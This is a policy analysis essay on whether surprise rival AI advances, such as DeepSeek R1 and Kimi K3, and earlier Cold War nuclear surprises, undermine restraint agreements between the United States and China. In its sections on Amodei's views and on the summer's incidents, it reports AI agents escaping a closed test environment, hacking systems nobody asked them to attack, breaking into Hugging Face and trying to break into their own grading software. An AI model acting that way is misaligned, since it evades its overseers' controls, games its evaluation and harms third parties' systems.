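# Surprise rival breakthroughs and the durability of AI restraint agreements

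## What an AI restraint agreement would require and how a rival's advance could break it

An AI restraint agreement is a negotiated commitment by rival states or companies to slow, cap or halt the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The United States and China, home to most of the companies that build such models, have not reached one.

A rival's surprise advance could break an AI restraint agreement. A party, meaning a state or company bound by the agreement, may sign believing it is ahead or at least level, then learn that a rival has done something the party's own experts thought was years off. American officials and investors experienced something like this in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called R1. Whether such a shock would end an agreement depends partly on what the agreement limits and partly on what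 the surprise is.

### What the parties would have to limit

The parties need to limit something they can count. They worry about capability, but it is awkward to write into a treaty because tests cover only part of what a model can do, and nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. An agreement can instead limit an input to the model. The usual candidate is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Outsiders have some chance of noticing the largest training runs, which need many thousands of specialised chips in buildings with a very large power supply. A limit on the training compute of any one model is called a compute cap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research organisation, has put such limits into a draft treaty.

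A known weakness of compute caps is that they limit capability less as algorithmic efficiency rises. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields, and it rises as researchers find better methods. As a rough guide, capability depends on compute multiplied by efficiency. Suppose the parties cap training at 10^25 FLOP and efficiency then triples each year (a rate chosen only for illustration). Two years later, a developer at the cap can build what would have taken 9 × 10^25 FLOP on the day of signing, without breaking any rule. Better methods also come from small experiments and from people thinking, neither of which satellite images can detect.

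Besides agreeing on a number, the parties would need verification, a means of checking each other's compliance without relying on trust. They would also have to decide who must join, what happens after a breach, and what escape clauses to include. An escape clause sets the conditions under which a party may suspend, adjust or end its obligations.

### Why rivals who want restraint may still advance

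Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to describe the basic difficulty. Two rivals each choose between restraint and advancing, and neither can see or control the other's choice. Each would most like to advance while the other holds back, then for both to hold back, then for both to race, and would least like to hold back alone. Advancing is therefore better for each rival whatever the other does, because it wins a lead if the other holds back and avoids being left behind if the other races. As a result, both race, although both would have preferred mutual restraint.

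That result assumes that each party chooses only once, without knowing the other's choice. Real rivals choose repeatedly and can watch each other, so whether restraint lasts depends on the response window, the time a party has to detect and answer a rival's breakout before its own position is lost. A breakout is a secret or sudden advance meant to gain a lead before the other side can respond. Cheating gains little when the window is long, because the victim catches up, but a short window gives even a well-meaning party reason to move first.

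The ranking of outcomes may also be wrong. A government might believe that very capable AI built in haste would endanger everyone, including the country that built it, and so prefer mutual restraint even to winning alone. Theorists call this an assurance game. Each side holds back as long as it is confident that the other is doing so, and restraint fails because a side fears the other is racing, not because it wants to get ahead. In either game, a surprise advance is dangerous because it can convince a party that it has less time to respond than it thought, and can destroy the confidence that kept a willing party in the agreement.

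### Defection, withdrawal and erosion

"Breaking" an agreement can refer to several acts. Defection means exceeding the limits, openly or in secret, while the obligations still apply. Lawful withdrawal means leaving under the agreement's terms, normally with notice and a stated reason. A party that withdraws has ended its restraint, but the other parties know it is no longer bound and have had some time to prepare.

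Erosion is slower and harder to see. No party leaves or admits to a violation, but officials interpret the text more and more loosely. If a cap covers "training", a developer under pressure could argue that the long round of further learning after a model's initial training is "refinement" and falls outside the cap. An exemption for safety research could stretch to cover most of a company's work. Each interpretation might be legally defensible, but after a few years the cap would restrain very little.

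A surprise can set off any of the three. A government that suspects cheating but cannot prove it may start a secret programme of its own as insurance. A government facing an angry legislature may give notice of withdrawal, which is visible and looks decisive. Officials who want to keep the agreement but also catch up will be tempted to reinterpret it. Reinterpretation deserves more attention than it tends to get, because an agreement may formally survive a shock but lose most of its content.

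### Four things a surprise may be

A surprise advance first appears as a model, a set of test scores, and perhaps a startlingly low cost figure. At least four different events could produce this evidence, and on the first day they would look much the same.

A party may have violated the cap in secret, for example by training in a data centre it never declared. The other parties then have to establish the facts quickly, because every week of diplomacy leaves them less time to respond. Their response also needs to leave the violator worse off than if it had complied, because if they do nothing, every party will conclude that the cap is optional. They can demand access to the site, suspend their own obligations in proportion to the violation, and ultimately leave the agreement.

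A party may instead have stayed under the cap and found a better training method. This isn't cheating, and punishing it would give every developer a reason to hide the next discovery. But the cap no longer limits capability to the level the parties intended. They need to revise the agreement, either by lowering the cap or by letting the other parties close the capability gap within agreed bounds. If the agreement has no procedure for changing the cap, the parties can only accept the gap or withdraw.

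The advance may come from a non-party, a state or company outside the agreement. For example, a developer in a third country might overtake the capped models of the United States and China while both kept their commitments. If either withdrew, the two would be racing each other again, and the outsider would be no slower. They would do better to act together by offering the outsider membership, cutting off its supply of chips, or jointly raising their own limits. Cooperation is harder if the outsider runs on chips that one party sold it or works from that party's territory, because the other party will suspect, perhaps correctly, that the outsider is a proxy.

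The advance may also be smaller than the headlines suggest. A developer can choose flattering tests, or quote the cost of the final training run without the experiments that preceded it. It can also train its model on the outputs of a rival's model (distillation) and present the result as independent progress. The sensible response is to test the model and wait for the results, which does little harm if the claim is hollow. The risk is that a government commits itself publicly before the results are in.

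Actual cases will often be mixtures, such as a real gain in efficiency accompanied by an exaggerated claim about its cost. A party that mistakes a lawful discovery for cheating may wreck a working agreement, while one that dismisses real cheating as hype may run out of time to respond. Neither assumption is a safe default, so the agreement has to provide some way of telling lawful discoveries, cheating and hype apart.

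### Where matters stand in late 2026

The United States and China have started to talk about AI but have agreed to little else so far. China's Ministry of Commerce said in September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, which followed, ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

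The visit did produce a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents. Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) lists AI seventh among the visit's eight agreed outcomes. Washington calls the forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue because the Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI". The White House said the forum would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

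Expectations for that meeting were modest and fairly technical. According to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary based partly on conversations with people close to the talks, the first task is to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and the next is to settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what follows if it fails to. On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described similar aims, including sharing methods for testing models and having a direct line for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The plan contained no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

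Presidents Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", and added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A day later he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026).

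Bessent gave a narrower and more concrete account, saying the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how that would work in practice.

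With six days left in November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the next round of the dialogue as due that month, and no session appears to have been publicly reported since. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The measures agreed so far do not limit what either country may train. The incident channel is the most relevant to a surprise advance, because one government could use it to ask the other for an explanation before reacting. It is unclear whether either would use it that way, since "incident" better describes a model that has escaped control than one that is unexpectedly good. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

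The two governments also differ on who should make the rules. China's foreign ministry said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, with bilateral talks alongside it. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

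### Amodei's pacing proposals

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has gone further than either government. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up. He was explicit that pacing does not mean halting training. His plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order:

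- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
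- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that this is possible, and take the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously.

Amodei (2026) returned to the plan in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He named China as the partner for the third step and paired coordination with "holding the line on export controls", the American restrictions on selling advanced chips. He also outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He rejected a pause or a stop as infeasible and undesirable.

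The plan is vulnerable to a surprise Chinese advance at its second step, when American companies would slow down together before China has agreed to anything and no Chinese developer is bound. Amodei expects coordinated pacing to gain time without giving up the American lead. That works only while the lead is longer than the delay, and nobody can measure the lead exactly. Suppose American companies believe they are nine months ahead and spend six of those months on safety work. If a Chinese release then showed that the lead had been only three months, they would be three months behind and would immediately face pressure to drop the arrangement.

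### Two starting positions

People who distrust restraint fear that it hands the lead to a rival. Bessent said America's biggest risk on AI is China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). After Shenzhen, he added that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models already being used for cyberattacks.

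Despite the rhetoric, the argument against one-sided restraint is serious. If one side slows and the other does not, the other side still builds the dangerous system, and the side that slowed has less power to shape what follows. When nobody can verify restraint, it also places the greatest burden on whoever practices it most honestly.

The opposing view is that an unrestrained race is the greater danger, because the winner may not control what it has built. Amodei's September essay argues that this danger has become more pressing for two reasons. First, AI now does enough of the work of building AI that progress has sped up sharply since about the summer. Second, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the software that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei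 worries that within six to twelve months a more capable, similarly misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That is a forecast by one company's chief executive. The incident did not show that agents could cause harm on that scale, but it is evidence that the danger does not depend on which country is ahead.

The two positions partly overlap. Amodei also holds that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and Bessent supports the dialogue and the incident channel. They disagree about how much of a lead it is safe to give up, and a rival's surprise advance would not settle that. Someone who fears losing the lead would take it as proof that restraint had failed, while someone who fears the race would see a rival closer to building something it could not control and would want the agreement tightened.

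## What DeepSeek in 2025 and Kimi K3 in 2026 did to existing restraint

Twice in eighteen months, a Chinese company released a model much closer to the best American ones than Washington had expected. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Share prices fell after both releases, and American politicians soon warned of losing the race. The two episodes are the closest thing available to a test of the claim that a surprise advance destroys restraint.

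R1 or K3 supports that claim only if some restraint existed beforehand and the model's release weakened it. No restraint agreement was in force at the time of either release. There were looser restraints, including a reporting rule, voluntary government reviews, and companies' own decisions about when a model was ready for release.

### DeepSeek R1 and the panic a week later

DeepSeek published R1, which anyone could download, on the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. On mathematics and coding tests, it roughly matched o1, the best reasoning model OpenAI then sold. DeepSeek had said the final training run for the underlying model cost less than $6 million, a tiny sum by the standards of American AI companies.

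Investors took a week to react. On Monday 27 January, with DeepSeek's chatbot at the top of Apple's American app store, the chip designer Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, or almost $600 billion. No company had ever lost more in one day on an American exchange. The Nasdaq Composite index fell 3.1%. Nvidia's shares rose by about 9% the next day.

Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry that Monday and said cheaper methods could be a good thing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that R1 was impressive for its price, and that OpenAI would deliver much better models and "pull up some releases".

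Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day R1 came out, but R1 did not cause the repeal. The panic over R1 started a week later, and the Republican Party had promised the repeal in its platform of July 2024. Biden's order was the closest thing the United States had to a binding federal rule on frontier AI. It required developers to tell the government about any training run above 10^26 FLOP and to share the results of their safety tests.

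Two other decisions that look like responses to DeepSeek also came before the sell-off. On 21 January, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. Two days later, Trump ordered agencies to find and undo any actions they had taken under Biden's order that hindered AI development.

### Which restraint weakened after R1

Altman's promise to bring releases forward has the clearest link to R1, since he made it in a message about R1 on the day of the panic. Its effect is harder to establish. OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but Altman had said on 17 January that it was about two weeks away. OpenAI did not say which releases it had moved or whether it had cut any testing to move them. Its next flagship, GPT-5, did not come out until August.

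OpenAI's change to its safety policy that April may matter more for the design of agreements. The company wrote that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which gave a self-imposed commitment an escape clause. The wording covers any developer, and American competitors were pressing OpenAI too, so DeepSeek was at most one reason for the change.

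The change of administration explains the American position at the Paris AI summit better than R1 does. Trump's party had campaigned against AI rules six months before R1 existed. R1 may have sharpened the tone of Vice President JD Vance, who told the summit on 11 February, two weeks after the panic over R1, that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The United States then declined to sign a declaration that about 60 countries, including China, had endorsed, although it had signed the declaration of the first such summit in 2023. Britain also refused to sign, partly because it found the text too weak on national security. The declaration set no limits on anyone's models, so the American refusal gave up little restraint.

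R1 had a more direct effect on the politics of chips. On 29 January, Amodei published an essay arguing that DeepSeek's results made export controls more important. Around the same time, the leaders of the House committee on China asked the White House to consider restricting the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with existing controls. In April the government began requiring a licence to sell H20s to China, and in July it relented.

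An export control limits what a rival can build without limiting the country that imposes it. The calls for tighter controls are therefore evidence of a more hostile rivalry, but they don't show that any country abandoned its own restraint. Tighter controls would still matter to an agreement, because a party that responds to a surprise by cutting off its partner's access to chips gives the partner a reason to leave.

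In 2025, officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked four efforts to restrict the Chinese models themselves, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would have barred Americans from accessing their models without a licence, and it circulated draft rules that summer. The White House considered an order that would have made American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted Chinese models. Security agencies considered issuing a public warning.

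In June 2026, seventeen months after DeepSeek set off the largest one-day loss in stock-market history, the US had still not blacklisted the company, which was the most obvious sanction. An interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

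### The restraint in place before Kimi K3

The United States had more restraints on AI in place by the summer of 2026, some of them created by the Trump administration. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that in May the administration was quietly reviving government review of powerful models before their release, a Biden-era idea its own officials had once mocked. Semafor reported that an executive order in June then set up a voluntary review process.

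Some of the intervention that June was compulsory. The administration blocked two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national security grounds and restored access several weeks later, according to *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026). OpenAI said it would restrict the release of a new model at the government's request. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) describes the Anthropic episode more narrowly, as a brief disruption for foreign nationals and some users outside the United States. On either account, the government showed that it could hold back an American frontier model.

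About five weeks before K3 came out, Anthropic proposed a law that would let the government block any frontier model that failed independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue.

Days after the disruption to Anthropic's models, the Chinese developer Z.ai announced its GLM-5.2 with a post declaring that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment", as Gordon recounts. Z.ai, which was outside the restraint, was already advertising that freedom before the surprise of K3.

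### The release of K3 and the sell-off of 17 July

Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights on the 27th. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. K3 has 2.8 trillion, more than any earlier model with published weights. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website or app). Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens (the word fragments a model produces), compared with $50 for Fable 5.

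Gordon writes that K3 surprised many observers, including Amodei, who had not expected a Chinese model to come this close to the best American ones for another six months. Chow (2026) reports in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead seemed, in Washington, to have shrunk from months to weeks.

This time investors reacted within a day. On Friday 17 July the chipmaker TSMC fell 7%, and SoftBank, whose shares investors often treat as a stand-in for OpenAI, fell 9%. South Korea's main share index lost more than 6% and Japan's Nikkei more than 4%, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese open-source model just triggered another AI selloff*. By 2pm in New York, the Nasdaq 100 was down only 1.0% and Nvidia 1.2%, compared with the 17% Nvidia lost over R1. Chip shares kept falling, and Quartz's *A little-known Chinese AI startup shook Wall Street* reported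 that the semiconductor index entered a bear market, usually defined as a fall of 20% from its peak.

K3 was only part of the reason. A sell-off in chip shares had already started, and The Next Web also cites disappointing company results, the Iran war and fears about interest rates. It includes TSMC among the disappointments even though the company had just reported a 77% jump in quarterly operating profit, but investors may have expected more.

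The steepest fall that Gordon reports was in shares of Z.ai, a Chinese developer whose model competes with Kimi, which dropped by almost 30% in Hong Kong. If investors had been pricing in a shift of power from America to China, a leading Chinese developer should have gained. They seem to have been more worried that cheap models would destroy everyone's profits, including the return on the roughly $700 billion that the largest American technology companies were spending on AI infrastructure that year. Such a fall is a poor measure of strategic danger, although a government under pressure may well treat it as one.

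### Sacks and the case against pre-approval

Within a day, David Sacks was using K3 to argue against US restrictions on AI. He had given up the title of White House AI czar but still co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. His widely repeated argument comes from a post on X on Friday 17 July, quoted by Axios. He called K3's results "concerning" and noted that a Chinese model had taken first place on the Frontend Code Arena ranking for the first time. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, arguing that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and the push for federal agencies to approve models before release.

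His statement to Axios was calmer. He believed the United States would win if it kept to Trump's approach, and thought the danger was in giving that up for "bureaucratic controls".

Sacks used a ranking for one kind of programming to argue against federal pre-approval, which was still only a proposal. The reviews set up in June were voluntary, so K3's success could hardly show that mandatory approval had slowed American developers. His better argument was that the rest of the world would not follow American rules. This non-party problem is real for any restraint that binds only American companies. Axios plausibly reads the post as a reply to Anthropic's proposal, but it also notes that Sacks had been recommending the same policy for years, so K3 gave him a new argument for a view he already held.

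Sacks also attacked the restraint that companies impose on themselves. Over the following weekend, he blamed the guardrails on American models for making the country less competitive and singled out Anthropic, according to *What will the White House do about China's new AI models?* (Nusca, 2026). Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, sided with Sacks and called an OpenAI executive a "supreme idiot" for disagreeing. Nusca adds that the administration had recently been moving towards more intervention, which put it at odds with Sacks.

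By the following Friday, Sacks was playing down the surprise. Others had begun to cite K3 as a reason to restrict Chinese models, and he wrote that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop" and that light regulation was working, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* reported. Within a week, he had gone from treating K3 as a warning that America might lose to dismissing the alarm over it, and he recommended fewer rules in both cases.

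### The threat to block Chinese models

Several officials wanted to respond to K3 by acting against the company that made it. On 20 July, Axios reported signs that the administration might ban advanced Chinese models, reviving the efforts that had failed in 2025. The revival was due partly to K3 and partly to personnel changes, since some of the officials who had resisted such measures had left and national security hawks had grown louder. The idea predated K3. One of Axios's sources said that every three to five months, leading American AI companies or their allies had approached the administration with a plan to ban open models.

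Treasury Secretary Bessent made the threat of sanctions public on Tuesday 21 July, saying of the alleged distillation of American models that "we have the ability to sanction them", according to Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026). On Wednesday Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable and suggested that it had also evaded the export controls on Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department opened a formal investigation into how Moonshot and other Chinese firms were using such chips.

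It is safer to say that Trump's officials considered banning Chinese models than that he threatened to do so. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) attributed the threat to Trump himself on 23 July, but it doesn't quote him making it. The AFP report that Asharq Al-Awsat carried a day later mentions only reports that the government was weighing a ban or curbs. When reporters asked Trump on 27 July whether China was stealing American technology, he replied that "they're looking at us, and we're looking at them" and that the United States was well ahead (Telangana Today, *US ahead of China in AI, says Trump*, 2026).

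The idea of a ban quickly met opposition at home. On 22 July, 179 start-ups wrote to the administration, arguing that a ban would be "a tax on intelligence". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said American companies should "absolutely" be free to use Chinese models. OpenAI stood to gain from a ban, but its president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) on 23 July that the company did not want one. By the next day the White House was defending open models in general while accusing Moonshot in particular. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested that this distinction might become the basis for narrower action. The administration eventually turned to making American models more competitive, according to a New York Times report summarised by The Decoder. The options it had considered included a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese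 makers of open models.

China's commerce ministry had already accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" on 27 July and threatened countermeasures, according to The Express Tribune's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026). In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and also argued that distillation was common in both countries.

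These exchanges suggest how a surprise might play out under an agreement. Kratsios, a senior official, publicly alleged theft and evasion only six days after K3's release and five days before its weights were due. He may have had good evidence, since Anthropic can see who has been querying its models. But the White House committed itself to an explanation before outside experts could examine K3 itself. Under a compute cap, the equivalent would be one party publicly accusing another of defection within a week, followed by a denial and a threat to retaliate.

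### What happened to the testing regime

The restraint that Sacks attacked survived, at least in its voluntary form. Trump's June order had set a 1 August deadline for a framework on evaluating models before deployment. On 4 August, less than three weeks after K3, the White House met AI companies to discuss the finished framework for testing frontier models' cybersecurity risks, according to *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026).

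This is some of the best evidence against the claim that surprises destroy restraint, because officials continued an existing restraint after the shock. But voluntary testing is only a small burden on developers, and it does not cap what they may build. A government could fear China and still want to know whether an American model can break into computer systems.

The framework also did not cover K3. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains that it left out open models and that the administration had designed it around cooperation with willing developers, so it could not reach a laboratory in Beijing. Anthropic's stronger proposal, a legal power to block releases, had not become law when K3 appeared. K3 may have made it harder to pass, but that is a guess, because there are no votes from before and after the release to compare.

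### Why calls for restraint grew after K3

When K3 came out, Axios described chief executives as arguing that they could not slow down for fear that China would catch up. Two months later Amodei published his call for pacing, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported slowing the industry down so that safety measures could catch up, according to *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). Later in September, the American and Chinese governments discussed AI and agreed to keep doing so regularly. Support for restraint therefore grew after China had come closer than expected, which counts against the view that a surprise advance reliably destroys restraint.

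K3 surprised Amodei, whose company made the model that Moonshot had supposedly copied, yet he still asked for a slower pace. His plan kept the export controls, however, and Anthropic had been proposing tougher rules before K3, so the surprise confirmed his views on China without weakening his views on safety. Sacks would add that large American developers profit from rules that burden smaller competitors. That may be true of a licensing law, but it doesn't explain as well why a company would want limits on its own speed.

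The summer's AI incidents probably created the most pressure for restraint. Mitchell reports that between 9 and 13 July, two OpenAI models that had escaped a closed test environment carried out about 17,600 hacking actions on the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack ended three days before K3's release, but OpenAI disclosed it in the week after the release, so Washington had to deal with both at once. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argued on 24 July that a model's behaviour mattered more than the quarrel over whose models to use.

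Trump raised both concerns in one answer on 29 July. Asked about the escape, he said "we're looking at controls", then added that he did not want restrictions that would let America "come in second to China". In his September essay, Amodei relied on the same incident and on how fast AI was improving AI, two reasons unrelated to China's progress.

Domestic politics also helped. It was an election year, voters were growing distrustful of AI companies, and people in both parties resented the spread of data centres into small towns. Xi was due at the White House in September, which gave officials a reason to avoid an open break with China over Moonshot.

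K3 may even have strengthened the case for talks. American regulators cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights, and nobody can recall the weights once they are public. An American official who worries about what such a model might do therefore has to deal with Beijing. It is not publicly known whether this reasoning influenced anyone in the White House, but it is one way a rival's advance could make an agreement more attractive.

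The president's position changed very little. In mid-September, a day after Amodei's call, he blamed "negative forces" for the warnings about AI and said that "whoever wins AI wins". On 26 September, just after Xi's visit, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he also rejected cooperation with China on the technology because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reported that he was still warning against such rules in November, days after his government had moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries. Support for restraint had grown mostly among developers, and the governments had agreed to talk but not to slow down.

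Sacks opposed restraint in July because China was catching up, and Trump opposed it in September because China was far behind. If a narrow lead and a wide one are both reasons to press on, the decision doesn't depend on news about the size of the lead, such as a rival's surprise breakthrough. A president who reasons this way would be unlikely to sign a restraint agreement at all. The more relevant case is a government that had accepted restraint and then learned its lead was smaller than it thought.

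### What can be learned without an agreement in force

No government had to choose between keeping a commitment and leaving it in either episode, so the two can't be used to estimate how often a surprise would break an agreement. They also involve only American reactions to Chinese open models. Nothing that happened in 2025 or 2026 shows how Beijing would respond to an unexpected American advance while it was holding back its own developers.

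A binding agreement would make restraint harder to abandon, because a government would have to give notice or be caught cheating, and would lose whatever it had gained from the other side's compliance. Without such an agreement, Altman could change OpenAI's release schedule after R1 with a post on X. But a surprise under a binding agreement would also create more pressure to abandon restraint. When K3 appeared in 2026, American companies were developing new models about as fast as they could, so nobody could blame a promise to China for the loss of their lead. Under a cap, people would blame the agreement, and suspicions of cheating would be stronger. Which effect would be stronger probably depends on the agreement's terms, and these two cases are not enough to tell.

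R1 and K3 brought Chinese developers close to the frontier, and K3 took first place in some rankings, but neither left the United States clearly behind. American companies could respond by releasing models they were already preparing. A surprise that put a rival a year ahead, or seemed to give it a decisive military advantage, would be a much harsher test of restraint.

Even so, the cases count against the strong version of the claim. Two well-publicised surprises did not stop a modest testing regime, and developers' support for slowing down grew after the second. The only damage that can be confidently traced to the releases is one company's promise to hurry and a round of threats against Chinese firms that the government mostly did not carry out.

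The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that a surprise gives people who already oppose restraint a good argument when attention is high. Sacks used K3 this way within a day, and the White House publicly accused Moonshot within six. The proposal for a broad ban lost momentum once companies that relied on Chinese models had time to object. The dangerous period for an agreement is therefore likely to be the first week or two, when a government can take a position that it will later find hard to abandon.

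## How earlier arms restraint fared when a rival surprised the other side

R1 and Kimi K3 surprised a government that had not promised to hold back. In four Cold War cases, a nuclear test surprised governments that were observing or debating some form of restraint. After the Soviet test of 1949, the United States rejected its scientists' advice to forgo the hydrogen bomb. An informal halt to nuclear testing collapsed in 1961. But after China's test in 1964 and India's in 1974, governments tightened the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons.

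### The Soviet atomic test of 1949

No treaty limited American weapons in 1949. Talks at the United Nations on international control of atomic energy had stalled, and the United States still believed it was the only country with the bomb. The CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have one by mid-1953, and possibly by mid-1950, according to Burr (2009) of the National Security Archive. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Three weeks later, a CIA office that had lost contact with the scientists tracing the explosion still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date.

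An American weather plane picked up radioactive dust between Japan and Alaska on 3 September. The detection system had already produced 111 false alarms, so the Air Force sent up more planes, and several laboratories analysed the samples. According to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, a panel of eminent scientists reviewed the evidence on 19 September and unanimously attributed the dust to an atomic bomb.

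President Truman hesitated to tell the public. Britain had just devalued the pound, the UN General Assembly was in session, and he was not yet certain that the Russians had a bomb. David Lilienthal, who chaired the commission, flew back from his holiday to argue for disclosure. About 300 people already knew, and his colleagues expected a leak.

Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September, two weeks after he received the first report of unusual radioactivity. He told Americans that other nations' development of atomic energy "was to be expected" and repeated his support for international control (Truman Library, 1949). According to the Greymouth Evening Star's *American Policy* (1949), Secretary of State Dean Acheson told reporters that the news should surprise nobody. The CIA's estimates had implied otherwise, but the message worked, and most newspapers covered the test calmly. Burr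 writes that Soviet leaders had kept the test secret to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own weapons work.

Congress was harder to reassure. Members of its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy were alarmed, and there was vague talk of military reprisals. The commission proposed speeding up its plans to make more bombs, but the committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, thought this was not enough.

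A week after the announcement, Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, proposed a more dramatic response. In a draft memorandum, he argued that the United States had lost its absolute superiority and could regain it only through a "quantum jump" to the hydrogen bomb. This weapon, then known as the Super, would use an atomic bomb to ignite a much larger explosion in hydrogen isotopes. American scientists had studied the idea for years without giving it high priority, and Truman seems not to have heard of it until Strauss raised it with one of his aides. By 10 October, two Berkeley physicists, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, had argued for the weapon in Washington and persuaded McMahon to support it.

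### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The commission consulted its General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer. They met on 29 and 30 October and judged that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. No one present endorsed a high-priority programme.

Six of the eight wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb unconditionally. They argued that it could become a means of genocide and that America's existing atomic bombs would be an adequate answer to a Soviet one.

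Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb. This was the closest the episode came to a restraint agreement, and it was quite well designed. Fermi and Rabi thought the United States could probably detect another power's test even without inspectors, and it would have its atomic bombs to fall back on if another country cheated.

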